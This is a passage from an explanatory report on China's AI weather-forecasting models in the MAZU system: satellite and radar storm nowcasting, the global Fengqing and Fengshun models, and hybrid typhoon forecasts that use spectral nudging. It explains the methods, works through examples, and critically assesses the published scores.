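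HKUST also shows one storm in detail, the extreme rain around Beijing on 29 July 2023 after Typhoon Doksuri. Four hours ahead, DDMS forecast the storm more accurately than PySTEPS, PredRNN v2 or NowcastNet, none of which produced a useful forecast. But the developers chose this case themselves, and a storm system linked to a typhoon is larger and better organised than the isolated thunderstorms that hit towns without warning.

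It is also unclear how well the scores apply to the model now in use, because they come from Fengyun-4A and the main satellite today is Fengyun-4B. 刘 (2026) reports that Fengyun-4C's sharper and more frequent images may improve the forecasts further. This is plausible, though the network will probably need retraining on them. Neither Global Times nor China Daily gives a score for the October 2026 version.

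Users will also get less than the full four hours, because scanning, sending the data to the ground and running the model all take time. Meteorological Technology International reports that faster computation is one of the developers' next goals. Forecasters may also wait for a second or third run before they trust a prediction of a storm that hasn't formed yet. Public warnings will come earlier only if forecasters are willing to act on these longer forecasts.

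### Fenglei and NowcastNet

Fenglei, the CMA's other storm model, starts from radar data. Tsinghua University and China's National Meteorological Centre developed its predecessor, NowcastNet, and published it in *Nature* in 2023. NowcastNet became Fenglei after passing the CMA's operational review in July 2024. Bi and Dai call it the first deep-learning nowcasting model in the world to enter official operation, but in their English summary they call it only the first at the National Meteorological Centre, where Dai is deputy director.

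NowcastNet has two main parts. The first is an evolution network, which uses recent radar images to estimate together how the rain is moving (*u* in the equation above) and where it is strengthening or weakening (*s*). Extrapolation estimates only *u*. The network then computes the forecast from both estimates under a built-in conservation rule, so rain cannot jump from one place to another. This forecast gives the broad pattern of rain, at scales of tens of kilometres.

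The second part, a generative network, takes the broad pattern and adds the small, intense cores that the first part cannot resolve, using random noise to vary them. Because the first part fixes the overall position and movement, the second is less likely to generate storms in unlikely places. The generated detail can still be wrong. For example, a realistic-looking core may be over the wrong valley.

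In the 2023 results, professional meteorologists judged NowcastNet's forecasts the best in about 71 per cent of severe-weather cases when compared with those of other leading AI models. This figure measures the meteorologists' preference, not how often the forecasts were right. For rain heavier than 16 mm per hour, NowcastNet's CSI was 0.30, which Bi and Dai say is well above that of physics-based forecasts. On the same assumption as before, this means it caught about 46 per cent of the heavy rain. NowcastNet's score is for intense rain on radar and DDMS's is for cloud seen from space, so the scores don't show that DDMS is better. HKUST's Beijing example doesn't show this either, because it compares the two at four hours and NowcastNet was built to forecast three hours ahead.

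A later evaluation covers Fenglei itself. 盛, 龙 and colleagues (2025), in *临近气象预报大模型"风雷"V1版本检验及个例评估*, compared it with optical flow on radar data from 2023:

- For severe echoes, the strong radar signals that indicate dangerous storms, Fenglei's threat score was 33 per cent higher. If optical flow had scored 0.15, for example, Fenglei would have scored 0.20.
- Its advantage was greater beyond one hour, where birth and decay matter most.
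- Its score fell fairly slowly over the three hours, and it predicted roughly the right total area of storms. Many nowcasts lose the strong echoes as they go on.

This is good evidence that Fenglei beats simple extrapolation. But optical flow is the easiest method to beat at two or three hours, and the two institutions that built the model also evaluated it. The 2023 data also predate Fenglei's operational service. For 2024, 盛 and colleagues present case studies in which Fenglei predicted, to some extent, the formation and decay of storms of different sizes. Case studies can show that a model is capable of this, but measuring how often it succeeds would require a score over a whole season.

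### Nowcasting without radar

Fenglei is of little use to a country without weather radars, and many of the countries MAZU is meant for have few or none. A satellite method needs no ground equipment except a way to receive the data. It also works over the sea and behind mountains that block a radar beam. Infrared images cover both day and night.

Satellites can have an advantage even where radars exist. DDMS's first author, Dai Kuai, told HKUST that radar detects raindrops and ice, so it often registers a storm only after the cloud is well developed. A satellite can detect the cooling cloud top earlier. But the cloud top may stay cold after the rain underneath has started to weaken.

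Radar therefore still adds information. The American model LightningCast, which predicts the chance of lightning in the next hour, originally used only satellite images. Its developers have since added radar data, and preliminary results show that this improves the forecasts, according to CIMSS's *LightningCast version 2*. Chinese researchers are also combining the two. *云曈* (张, 2026) describes a model that uses an hour of radar and Fengyun data to predict radar echoes up to three hours ahead. Like NowcastNet, it separates movement from local changes in strength. A country with one radar would probably do best with this kind of model near the radar and satellite nowcasts elsewhere.

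Poorer countries have other sources of satellite nowcasts besides MAZU. Partners in a WMO pilot project intend to supply AI products, and the table shows those that need no radar, as WMO (2025) describes them.

| Supplier | Forecast | Satellite data | Lead time | Detail | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Thunderstorms | Fengyun-4B | 2 hours | 4 km | Asia |
| CIMSS (United States) | Thunderstorms | Himawari-9, GOES | 2 hours | 2 km | Asia, Latin America |
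| DWD (Germany) | Thunderstorms | Meteosat | 2 hours | 3–5 km | Africa |
| Google | Rain | Meteosat | Undecided, perhaps up to 24 hours | 5 km | Africa |
| RIKEN (Japan) | Rain | Several, microwave and infrared | 6 hours | 10 km | All three |

The CMA's product is for Asian users such as the weather services of Vietnam and Thailand. There is no Chinese product for Africa, perhaps because the Fengyun-4 satellites have a poor view of the continent. Su Hui, who leads the HKUST research, says the DDMS algorithm can work with data from other satellites, so an African version could in principle use Meteosat. However, the published tests are for Asia, and storms over the Sahel or the Congo Basin may develop differently, so the model would first need training and testing there.

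HKUST describes DDMS as the first AI system able to forecast thunderstorm development four hours ahead. Six-hour rain nowcasts already existed, and *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (2025) reports some skill up to 24 hours for a model that combines Fengyun-4A images with forecasts from the global AI model FuXi. These systems predict different things at different levels of detail, so their lead times are not directly comparable.

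From May 2025, the WMO project ran nowcasts from China, the United States, South Korea, Hong Kong and others side by side over southern China and Southeast Asia. For lightning, it checked the CMA's Fengyun-4B product and the CIMSS model against a global record of where lightning struck, which is a much better test of danger than cloud images. The organisers also planned to ask forecasters for their opinions before choosing products for developing countries. The CMA helps lead the project, since Dai Kan, Bi's co-author, is one of its two chairs. Even so, including competitors' models and an outside record of lightning leaves less room for a flattering result than a developer's own test.

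It is unclear whether MAZU's users abroad can already run the October 2026 storm model. The CMA launched its Satellite AI Box three months before the model, and neither Global Times nor China Daily reports that the model is available on the box or the cloud service. If it is added to either, a weather service without radar would get a forecast map every 15 minutes, but it would need its own rain gauges or lightning data to find out how far ahead the forecasts are reliable.

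## Global AI forecasts for days and weeks ahead

A forecast for next week has to cover the whole globe because the weather that reaches a country then may now be across an ocean. MAZU uses one AI model, Fengqing, for the first 15 days and another, Fengshun, for the weeks after that, when only averages and probabilities are predictable.

### How a global model works

*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) lists the maps that FuXi, the Fudan University model, takes as input. Five variables describe the upper air: temperature, humidity, two components of wind, and geopotential, which gives the height of pressure surfaces. FuXi uses each of these at 13 pressure levels, plus five variables at or near the surface, which makes 5 × 13 + 5 = 70 maps. On a 0.25-degree grid, each map has about a million points, and one state of the atmosphere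 takes about 73 million numbers.

FuXi was trained on 39 years of the ERA5 reanalysis. At four atmospheric states a day, that is about 57,000 examples, which is plenty for ordinary weather but includes few disasters of any one kind.

Training shrinks the difference between the model's output and the reanalysis, and the loss function defines how to measure that difference. Many early models used the squared error:

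*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Here *f*ᵢ is the forecast of one variable at one grid point, *y*ᵢ is the reanalysis value, and *w*ᵢ is a weight, usually smaller for the small grid cells near the poles.

Each six-hour step starts from the output of the last, so every step adds a new error and usually enlarges the existing one. Suppose each step enlarges the existing temperature error by 4 per cent and adds 0.03 degrees. The error is then 0.13 degrees after one day and 2.9 degrees after ten, although the new errors from the 40 steps total only 1.2 degrees. In practice, the growth levels off once the forecast is no more accurate than the weather from a random day in the same season.

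One remedy is to take fewer steps. Pangu-Weather, which Huawei released in 2023, has separate networks for 6-hour and 24-hour steps, so it can forecast ten days ahead in 10 steps instead of 40.

### Why squared error produces averages

Let *Y* be tomorrow's wind at some place, which is still uncertain, and let *a* be the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(*a* − *Y*)²] = (*a* − E[*Y*])² + Var(*Y*).

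The forecast does not affect the second part, the variance of *Y*. The first part is zero when *a* equals E[*Y*], the average of the possible outcomes. A model that minimises squared error therefore learns to predict that average, even if the average is not a possible outcome.

Suppose a storm's wind will be either 10 or 50 m/s, with equal chance. A forecast of 30 m/s is always wrong by 20, so its squared error is 400. A forecast of either 10 or 50 m/s is right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, so its squared error averages 800. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is therefore 30 m/s, even though that wind speed will not occur.

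This flattens peaks on a map. For example, a storm might be equally likely to hit any one of five coastal towns, bringing winds of 50 m/s to that town and 10 m/s to the other four.

| Forecast | Expected squared error, all five towns |
|---|---|
| 50 m/s at one town, 10 m/s at the rest | 2,560 |
| 10 m/s everywhere | 1,600 |
| 18 m/s everywhere | 1,280 |

The best-scoring forecast has no storm in it. The realistic forecast scores worst because a misplaced storm counts as two errors, one where the storm should have been and one where it should not. The best-scoring map shows winds below the hurricane-force threshold of about 33 m/s, so a forecaster who relied on it would not issue a warning. Storms are flattened more at longer lead times because their possible positions are more spread out.

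A common way of scoring forecasts can be misleading for AI models. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe a WMO-backed comparison of AI, physics-based and hybrid models. They point out that many first-generation AI models were trained to minimise almost the same error that meteorologists use to rank forecasts, which gives these models an advantage that may be superficial.

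Ensemble models avoid the problem by training on a score for the whole set of forecasts. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average of |*x* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*x* − *x*′|.

Here *x* and *x*′ are forecasts from the ensemble and *y* is the actual outcome. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. In the example of the single place, an ensemble whose members all show 30 m/s scores 20. If half show 10 and half show 50, the first term is still 20, but two members now differ by 20 on average, so the score improves to 10. The network therefore scores best when it produces both possible outcomes in the right proportions. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECMWF model in which random noise fed into the network makes each member different.

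### Fengqing

The CMA and Tsinghua University released Fengqing in June 2024. According to Bi and Dai, it has 3 billion parameters and forecasts 69 variables. Pangu-Weather's two networks have 512 million parameters in total, according to *StretchCast* (2026). Fengqing was trained on 39 years of CRA, a Chinese reanalysis, rather than on ERA5. In December 2025, CGTN (2025) reported that later upgrades had added 11 variables, including precipitation and solar radiation.

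Fengqing converts the maps into a more compact internal form at several scales and computes the changes in that form. Its developers say this makes the steps easier to interpret physically. Its loss function also includes a penalty for breaking the conservation of energy, which discourages violations during training but does not rule them out. The penalty might also limit blurring, since a smoothed wind field contains less kinetic energy than one with a storm.

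The fullest published test is by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation on Operational Application*. They compared Fengqing with ECMWF's physics-based model over China and its surroundings in 2024:

- Fengqing's forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up stayed useful for more than 10 days. Bi and Dai put the limit at 10.5.
- Its temperature errors near the ground and about 1.5 km up were smaller, by as much as 37.66 per cent.
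- For rainstorms three to seven days ahead, its threat score was 43.53 per cent higher. If ECMWF's model had scored 0.10, for example, Fengqing would have scored about 0.14.
- It was better on typhoon tracks but underestimated typhoon intensity.

These are strong results, but they come from the institutions that built the model. The temperature figure is a maximum, not an average, and it uses the type of error that favours smooth forecasts. Li and colleagues write that Fengqing's "activity level" needs improvement at longer lead times. Activity measures how much a forecast varies, and low activity is a typical sign of smoothing, so the energy penalty has apparently not eliminated it. The rain result is harder to explain by smoothing, because smooth forecasts tend to miss heavy rain. However, the CMA's National Meteorological Centre (NMC) claims only that version 1.5's precipitation scores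 over ten days are "comparable" to those of physics-based models.

Good scores over China also do not show that Fengqing works well in Ethiopia or the Solomon Islands, which have different weather and fewer observations.

Fengqing appears to have no independent scores. *ExtremePhysBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of six AI models, includes the Chinese models Pangu-Weather and FengWu but not Fengqing. Independent scores could come quickly, because the NMC has released a runnable version of Fengqing with its code. The CMA has also contributed forecasts for 2024 to the WMO-backed comparison, in which some of each model's forecasts start from the same analyses. If the CMA's contribution includes Fengqing, outside researchers can score it on equal terms with the other models.

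Bi and Dai place Fengqing in the first tier of AI models worldwide. That may have been fair for single forecasts, but several of the leading systems of 2026 are ensembles. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. All four had better temperature scores than the physics-based ensemble when measured against ERA5. When measured against ECMWF's operational analyses, three of them had CRPS values 43 to 61 per cent worse two days ahead. Only Google's WeatherNext 2, whose developers had fine-tuned it on those analyses, was still ahead, by 31 per cent. The choice of reference could matter just as much for Fengqing's temperature scores. Its published results are for single forecasts, so they don't show how well it would estimate the chance of a flood.

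### Why MAZU also shows CMA-GFS

One reason to show the physics-based CMA-GFS next to Fengqing is that AI models produce only some of the variables that weather services need. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore conclude that AI models cannot yet directly replace physics-based ones. Another reason is that training a model to minimise squared error favours forecasts that understate a storm's peak, and physics-based models are not trained this way. A physics-based model may put the storm in the wrong place, but forecasters can still use its peak wind to judge how strong the storm could be.

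Forecasts from two different methods can also be checked against each other. Suppose each model's wind forecasts have a typical error of 4 m/s. Averaging the two forecasts would reduce this to 2.8 m/s if their errors were independent, but only to 3.5 m/s if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely, since models that start from the same analysis would share any error in it. Agreement between the models is therefore reassuring but not conclusive, and two single forecasts are far too few to give a probability.

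### Why forecasts for weeks ahead are different

According to Schloer and colleagues, a forecast retains almost no information about the atmosphere's starting state after two to three weeks. Slower influences remain, such as sea temperature, soil moisture and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of tropical storms that moves slowly eastwards. These make some kinds of weather more likely but do not determine what happens on a given day.

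Averaging over a week makes the weak signal easier to detect. Suppose slow influences make a place 1 degree warmer than normal for a week, while ordinary weather moves each day's temperature up or down by about 4 degrees. The chance that a particular day is warmer than normal is about 60 per cent. If the daily fluctuations were independent, averaging would reduce them to about 1.5 degrees, and the chance of a warmer-than-normal week would be 75 per cent. The real gain is smaller because one day's weather resembles the next.

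A forecast for the fourth week can therefore indicate that a wet week is more likely than usual, but it can't predict that a river will flood on a particular day. It can still be more specific than a seasonal outlook. For example, ECMWF (2026) explains that a seasonal forecast might indicate a higher cyclone risk across a broad part of the Indian Ocean, while a sub-seasonal forecast might indicate a higher risk for north-west Madagascar.

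### Fengshun

The CMA and Fudan University developed Fengshun. Their team page for an ECMWF competition, *CMAandFDU*, describes the design. The network takes in data from the two preceding days and moves forward a day at a time, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of the 168 needed with six-hour steps. To produce an ensemble of different forecasts, it adds random changes between its two main stages, having learned how large to make them.

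The design follows FuXi-S2S, which gives daily averages for up to 42 days. FuXi-S2S predicts sea surface temperature but includes no information about the land, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). The CMA now describes a wider system, with daily global forecasts of 29 air, ocean, land and ice variables for 60 days, according to Global Times' *China’s climate models MAZU, FengShun assist Nepal relief* (2026). A forecast for day 50 should not be taken as a prediction for that date.

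Fengshun, unlike Fengqing, has independent scores. In ECMWF's competition, the AI Weather Quest, teams submit forecasts each week before the weather happens, so nobody can tune a model to the answers. They forecast average temperature and pressure and total rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each variable, they give the probability that the result will fall in each fifth of its historical range. The skill score compares these probabilities with climatology, which gives every fifth a 20 per cent chance:

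skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of climatology).

The error is the sum of squared differences between the cumulative probabilities and the outcome. Suppose a team gives the five categories, from coldest to hottest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. Its skill is 0.36 if the week falls in the hottest fifth and −0.47 if it falls in the coldest. A confident forecast can therefore score worse than no forecast, and a team needs to be right more often than not to keep its skill above zero.

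The CMA and Fudan team entered three versions:

- Fengshun is the lightweight model and predicts the five probabilities directly.
- FengshunAdjust combines several AI models.
- FengshunHybrid adds physics-based forecasts, including ECMWF's.

The team came second in autumn 2025, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025). FengshunHybrid won the March–May 2026 season, and FengshunAdjust was leading the next one when the team wrote its abstract for a WMO (2026) webinar. These results put the Fengshun family among the world's best systems for this range.

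The lightweight version is weaker. Schloer and colleagues compared its entries with ECMWF's models over 29 weeks from August 2025. Averaged over the three variables, it scored significantly below ECMWF's AI entry, which was about level with ECMWF's physics-based model. However, Fengshun had the highest average score for rain. Schloer's team built the rival AI model, but all the forecasts were public and subject to the same competition rules.

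Combining AI with physics-based models seems to work better than AI alone. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, found that over the first two seasons very few AI systems significantly beat the leading physics-based models, and those that did used physics-based forecasts as input. The consistent leader was a Microsoft-led system that corrects ECMWF's forecasts. FengshunHybrid significantly improved on ECMWF's physics-based model mainly for rain.

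*Assessment of Pentad-Scale Prediction Skill of the Fengshun Model for Midsummer Temperature* (Liu, Xin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Fengshun's developers, also compares the model with ECMWF's for China. It covers five-day average temperatures for July and August from 2017 to 2021. Fengshun's forecast maps of departures from normal correlated better with the real ones than ECMWF's did, by 18.4 per cent overall and 260 per cent about 30 days ahead. A gain of 260 per cent means ECMWF's correlation at that range must have been very low. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.18 would be enough.

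Fengshun was relatively weak about 10 to 15 days ahead, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to too little information about the surface. Fengqing's useful range also ends around then, so MAZU may have a weak spot between the two models' ranges, at least for summer temperatures in China.

The developers say that Fengshun's competition entries also smooth out local detail and start from ERA5 data that arrive about six days late. To forecast day 19, the model must therefore predict about 25 days beyond its starting data. The team planned to switch to ECMWF's real-time data, which would shorten the delay but leave the model dependent on Europe for its starting state.

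It is also unclear how far the scores apply to MAZU, because the version that supplied 60-day forecasts after the Nepal disaster may differ from all three entries and the scores are global averages. ECMWF plans to add regional scores (ECMWF, 2026), which would be more useful to a weather service in Colombo or Addis Ababa.

### Speed and cost

Sixth Tone reports that one AI model can forecast the next 24 hours of weather worldwide in 1.4 seconds, about 10,000 times faster than traditional methods. It also reports that AI can reduce computing costs to one-thousandth for forecasts of 15 to 60 days. It names no source for either claim.

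The first figure matches what Pangu-Weather's developers published in 2023, so it probably describes that model. It does not describe Fengqing, which Bi and Dai say produces a 15-day forecast within three minutes, or up to 12 seconds per forecast day. That is still fast enough that the difference hardly matters to a forecaster. The factor of 10,000 implies that the conventional forecast takes nearly four hours, which fits Bi and Dai's statement that Pangu-Weather cut the time from hours to minutes. But AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs) and ECMWF's physics-based model runs on ordinary processors, so the speedup does not measure savings in energy or money.

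The origin of the one-thousandth figure is unclear, though the range of 15 to 60 days suggests it refers to Fengshun. The closest published measurement is for ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS. Schloer and colleagues report that one 46-day forecast runs about 920 times faster than the physics-based equivalent and uses about 1/200 of the energy. One-thousandth is therefore plausible for computing time but looks too optimistic for energy. Part of the reduction comes from AIFS-SUBS's coarser grid and its use of 18 vertical levels instead of 137. The physics-based model calculates roughly 80 times as many points.

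These figures cover only running a finished model. Niu Zeyi told Sixth Tone that most of the savings come from routine forecasts, while training, datasets and maintenance still need investment that many developing countries cannot afford. According to *StretchCast*, training a typical high-resolution global model takes tens to hundreds of GPUs several weeks. If training took 100 GPUs three weeks and each forecast took one GPU three minutes, training would use as much GPU time as about a million forecasts. A weather service running 50 forecasts four times a day would take almost 14 years to make that many.

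MAZU's users don't have to pay to train the models because the CMA has already trained them. They also don't pay for the reanalysis or the daily analyses, but they still have to cover staff, local data and upkeep.

A team at a regional climate centre in Kenya ran a free, open ECMWF model on a rented GPU for the AI Weather Quest. According to the team's slides at ECMWF's webinar, 50 forecasts took seven hours and cost about $40, plus $15 a week for storage. Yet the team's rain forecasts for the third week ahead scored below climatology in every week with a reported score. Schloer and colleagues found that a later version of this ECMWF model, designed for shorter forecasts, develops strong biases when it runs for weeks. To correct for such biases in their own competition entry, they ran 1,000 forecasts for past years for each target date, on top of the 200 for the date itself.

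## Typhoon forecasts that combine AI with a physics model

Fengqing predicts a typhoon's track better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but it underestimates the storm's strength, as other global AI models do. Niu Zeyi's group at the Shanghai Typhoon Institute has tried to correct this with a hybrid, in which an AI model guides the typhoon's track and a physics-based model calculates its winds and rain. Niu says the group's typhoon model is part of MAZU, but it is unclear which model that is.

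### Why the track is easier than the strength

A typhoon drifts with the winds around it, which depend on pressure patterns thousands of kilometres across. AI models predict these patterns well. But a typhoon's strongest winds blow in a ring that is often only 20 to 50 km from the centre. ERA5 has grid points about 28 km apart, so it blurs the ring, and AI models trained on it learn from typhoons that are weaker than the real ones.

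*A Data-Driven Regional Model for Skillful Medium Range Typhoon Prediction* (Niu, Huang et al., 2026) puts the average error of ERA5's typhoon winds at 9.0 m/s. A model that copied ERA5 perfectly would still be wrong by about 9 m/s. Training on squared error increases the error because it smooths the peaks.

*Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (Niu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares FuXi's forecasts for the 2024 typhoon season with those of the Shanghai Typhoon Model (SHTM), the regional physics-based model from the Fengyun-4B experiment described earlier. Five days ahead, FuXi's position error averaged 296.6 km and SHTM's 501.4 km. But FuXi's wind speed error was around 15 m/s, twice SHTM's 7.5 m/s. China's "typhoon" category runs from 32.7 to 41.4 m/s, so an error of 15 m/s can put a storm one or two categories too low.

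### How spectral nudging works

The hybrid, FuXi–SHTM, runs in three steps:

1. FuXi makes a global forecast from ECMWF's analysis, with output every six hours.
2. SHTM starts from the same analysis and computes a five-day forecast on a 9 km grid, for an area from 58°E to 173°E.
3. While SHTM runs, an extra term pulls its large-scale winds and temperatures towards FuXi's.

The third step is spectral nudging. For a variable *X* in the physics-based model, such as wind, and the AI forecast *A* of the same variable, the rate of change becomes

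∂*X*/∂*t* = *P*(*X*) + (1/*τ*) × (*A* − *X*)ₗ.

*P*(*X*) is the change that the model's own equations produce. The subscript l means that only the large-scale part of the difference is used, and *τ* sets how fast the pull works. FuXi–SHTM uses a *τ* of six hours to match the interval between FuXi's outputs.

To find the large-scale part, the software splits each map into waves of different lengths and keeps those that fit no more than eight times across SHTM's area. That area is roughly 8,600 km wide, so the shortest wave kept is about 1,070 km from crest to crest. A typhoon's core is far smaller than that, so the physics model simulates it without nudging.

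Suppose nudging acts alone and the AI forecast stays constant. The difference *D* between the models then shrinks exponentially:

*D*(*t*) = *D*(0) × e^(−*t*/*τ*).

The gap between the FuXi and SHTM steering winds falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after six hours, 14 per cent after 12 hours and 2 per cent after a day. For example, if FuXi has a steering wind of 5 m/s and SHTM has 3 m/s, the 2 m/s gap falls to about 0.7 m/s in six hours.

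In a real forecast, the gap between the two winds never closes completely, because SHTM's equations keep producing new differences. If the equations widen the gap by 0.05 m/s every hour, it settles at 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 m/s, where nudging reduces it as fast as the equations widen it. Without nudging, it would reach 6 m/s after five days. An error of 1 m/s in the steering wind moves a typhoon 86 km off course in a day.

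The method in Niu (2025), *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting*, does not nudge humidity, because earlier research found that doing so weakens simulated typhoons. It applies nudging only above about 1.5 km from the ground, since FuXi has too few levels below that to be a useful guide. Sea temperatures, which FuXi doesn't predict, come from ECMWF.

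Typhoon Yagi, which struck southern China in September 2024, is Niu's main example. SHTM alone forecast a track too far north and landfall too early, so its winds were also wrong after the third day. FuXi–SHTM's forecast track was close to the real one and stayed over the sea for longer. FuXi–SHTM also scored better for rain, most clearly for daily totals above 100 mm and 250 mm on the fifth day. A better track can therefore improve the wind and rain forecasts even though nudging doesn't adjust the storm's core.

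### Results for the 2024 season

Most earlier tests of such hybrids covered single storms. Niu and colleagues tested theirs on all 26 storms of the 2024 season in the western North Pacific. The comparison includes 171 forecasts at the start time but only 35 at 120 hours, probably because many storms did not last long enough. The table compares FuXi–SHTM with FuXi alone.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Track error | Intensity error |
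|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 78 | 16.5% lower | 59.7% lower |
| 120 hours | 35 | 5.2% lower | 47.6% lower |

The intensity figures are large mainly because FuXi forecasts intensity so poorly. SHTM on its own also had an error of about 7.5 m/s, so the hybrid was no better than the physics-based model it contains. The hybrid did beat ECMWF's physics-based model, which had an error of around 10 m/s. Averaged over the season, the claim in the paper's title that the hybrid outperforms both of its parts is true for track but not for intensity. For Yagi, the hybrid's clouds matched satellite images better than SHTM's did, and its surface wind pattern matched satellite radar measurements better than either part's did.

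Even the hybrid's advantage over FuXi in predicting storm tracks is uncertain. Its track error was 5.2 per cent smaller, or about 15 km on an error of 300 km, and 35 forecasts, many of them for the same storms, are too few to rule out chance. Most of the improvement came from storms that stayed at sea, where FuXi's forecasts were occasionally very far off. People most need warnings of storms that make landfall, and for the nine that the paper counts as doing so, FuXi and the hybrid were about equally accurate.

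A better AI model might improve track forecasts more than nudging does. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had an average track error of 239.2 km at 120 hours, 19 per cent lower than FuXi's. Nudging SHTM towards AIFS would be an obvious next experiment.

Niu and colleagues also reran the hybrid for Yagi on a 3 km grid. The track barely changed, as expected, since FuXi controls the large-scale winds, but the predicted wind speeds came much closer to the observed ones. The finer grid lets the model compute thunderstorms directly instead of approximating their effects, but it has about seven times as many points. If the time steps are also a third as long, each forecast takes over 20 times as much computing. The result comes from one forecast of one storm, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be over a season.

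### ECMWF's test of the same method

Canada's weather service tried spectral nudging towards an AI model in 2024, and ECMWF has since tested it on a much larger scale. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) nudged ECMWF's global physics-based model towards a specially trained version of AIFS. They ran more than 600 ten-day forecasts between June 2024 and February 2026.

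Their nudging is weaker. With a *τ* of 12 hours, a difference shrinks to 61 per cent of its original size in six hours, instead of 37 per cent. The nudging applies only to patterns longer than 2,000 km, and it starts gradually because the physics-based model is usually better in the first few hours.

The results for tropical cyclones mostly agree with those from Shanghai. Nudging cut track errors by up to about 50 km, equivalent to gaining 12 hours of lead time, and left intensity largely unchanged. But AIFS alone forecast tracks slightly better than the hybrid did, whereas FuXi alone forecast them worse than FuXi–SHTM. The hybrid's main advantage over AIFS was a realistic relation between a storm's central pressure and its winds.

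ECMWF's hybrid also had fewer very bad forecasts. Polichtchouk and colleagues counted the days when the pressure pattern predicted six days ahead had a correlation below 0.4 with the real one. The hybrid reduced the number from 12 to 5 over East Asia and from 6 to 3 over Europe. The nudging increased the computing needed to run the physics-based model by about 13 per cent.

This is good evidence that the method works with other models and in other oceans. The method could also reach MAZU through its CMA-GFS model. Polichtchouk and colleagues cite a 2026 study that nudged CMA-GFS towards FuXi.

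### Typhoons that turn suddenly

A hybrid that takes its steering winds from an AI model is likely to share that model's track errors. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares track forecasts from Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model for 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Both models started from ECMWF data. The last column gives the highest average error at any lead time up to 120 hours.

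| Type of track | Typhoons | Pangu-Weather's error relative to ECMWF's | Highest average error, Pangu-Weather / ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% lower | 245 / 277 km |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% higher | 400 / 354 km |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% lower | 241 / 403 km |

In 2023, Typhoon Khanun made two sharp turns within five days near Japan's Ryukyu Islands, and Pangu-Weather's track error was 18.8 per cent higher than ECMWF's. FengWu and FuXi gave results consistent with Pangu-Weather's across the three groups, so the weakness probably also affects the AI half of FuXi–SHTM.

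Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few sudden turns for AI models to learn them. But loops are even rarer, and Pangu-Weather forecast those far better than ECMWF did. The comparison included only seven loops and 14 sudden turns, so a few storms could account for much of either result.

They also propose a physical cause, which sounds plausible but conflicts with their own comparison. They say AI models do well when the subtropical high, a large area of high pressure over the western Pacific, is strong, because it then steers typhoons along predictable paths. When it is weak, they say, the typhoon's own structure has more influence on its path, and AI models represent that structure poorly. But they also write that the high was weaker for the storms Pangu-Weather predicted better. Either the paper mixes up the two groups of storms or the explanation is wrong.

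It is unclear whether nudging helps with sudden turns, and the 2024 test has no separate score for them. The physics-based half of a hybrid may catch a turn that depends on the storm's inner structure, but nudging will pull it towards the wrong answer if the turn depends on a change in the large-scale winds that the AI model misses. Niu told reporters in October 2026 that the group will work next on sudden turns and rapid strengthening (李, 2026, *95后“追风人”牛泽毅*).

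### Regional models built only from AI

Another approach is to replace the regional physics-based model with a second AI model. Niu's group has built one called HITS, which moves forward in six-hour steps:

*X*(*t* + 6) = *f*(*X*(*t* − 6), *X*(*t*), *G*(*t* + 6)).

*X* is the regional weather on a grid of about 10 km, and *G* is AIFS's large-scale forecast for the time that HITS is predicting. *G* gives the network an estimate of the steering winds at each step, so the network only has to add the detail.

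The group trained HITS on a reanalysis it had made with SHTM. Typhoon winds in this reanalysis have an average error of 4.9 m/s, compared with 9.0 m/s in ERA5. HITS's training score compares the shapes of rain bands and wind fields as well as values at each point, which reduces smoothing. In a test on the 27 typhoons of 2025, the best version's intensity error at 72 hours was 47.8 per cent lower than AIFS's, and its track errors were similar. Niu and colleagues report that it still underestimated Super Typhoon Ragasa's intensity by 10 to 15 m/s and had limited skill for winds above 50 m/s. They think the 9 km reanalysis is still too coarse for the strongest storms.

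DaYu-TC, from Fudan University and partners, has a similar structure, with a global AI model on a 0.25-degree grid and a regional one on a 0.1-degree grid (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both models had extra training that penalised errors in strong winds and low pressures more heavily. The regional model was trained on ECMWF's operational analyses, so it needs no special typhoon reanalysis.

Hou and colleagues tested the system on 16 storms from 2023. Adding the regional model cut the error in maximum wind by 22 to 33 per cent, depending on lead time. At 72 hours, DaYu-TC's errors were 12 per cent lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based model for wind and 26 per cent lower for central pressure. The advantage in wind held from 48 to 96 hours and covered 9 of the 16 storms. The regional model also improved the wind forecasts of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu by 23 to 29 per cent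 without retraining.

A five-day forecast takes 47 seconds on one GPU. For a small weather service, that is an advantage over FuXi–SHTM, a hybrid that still has to run a physics-based model.

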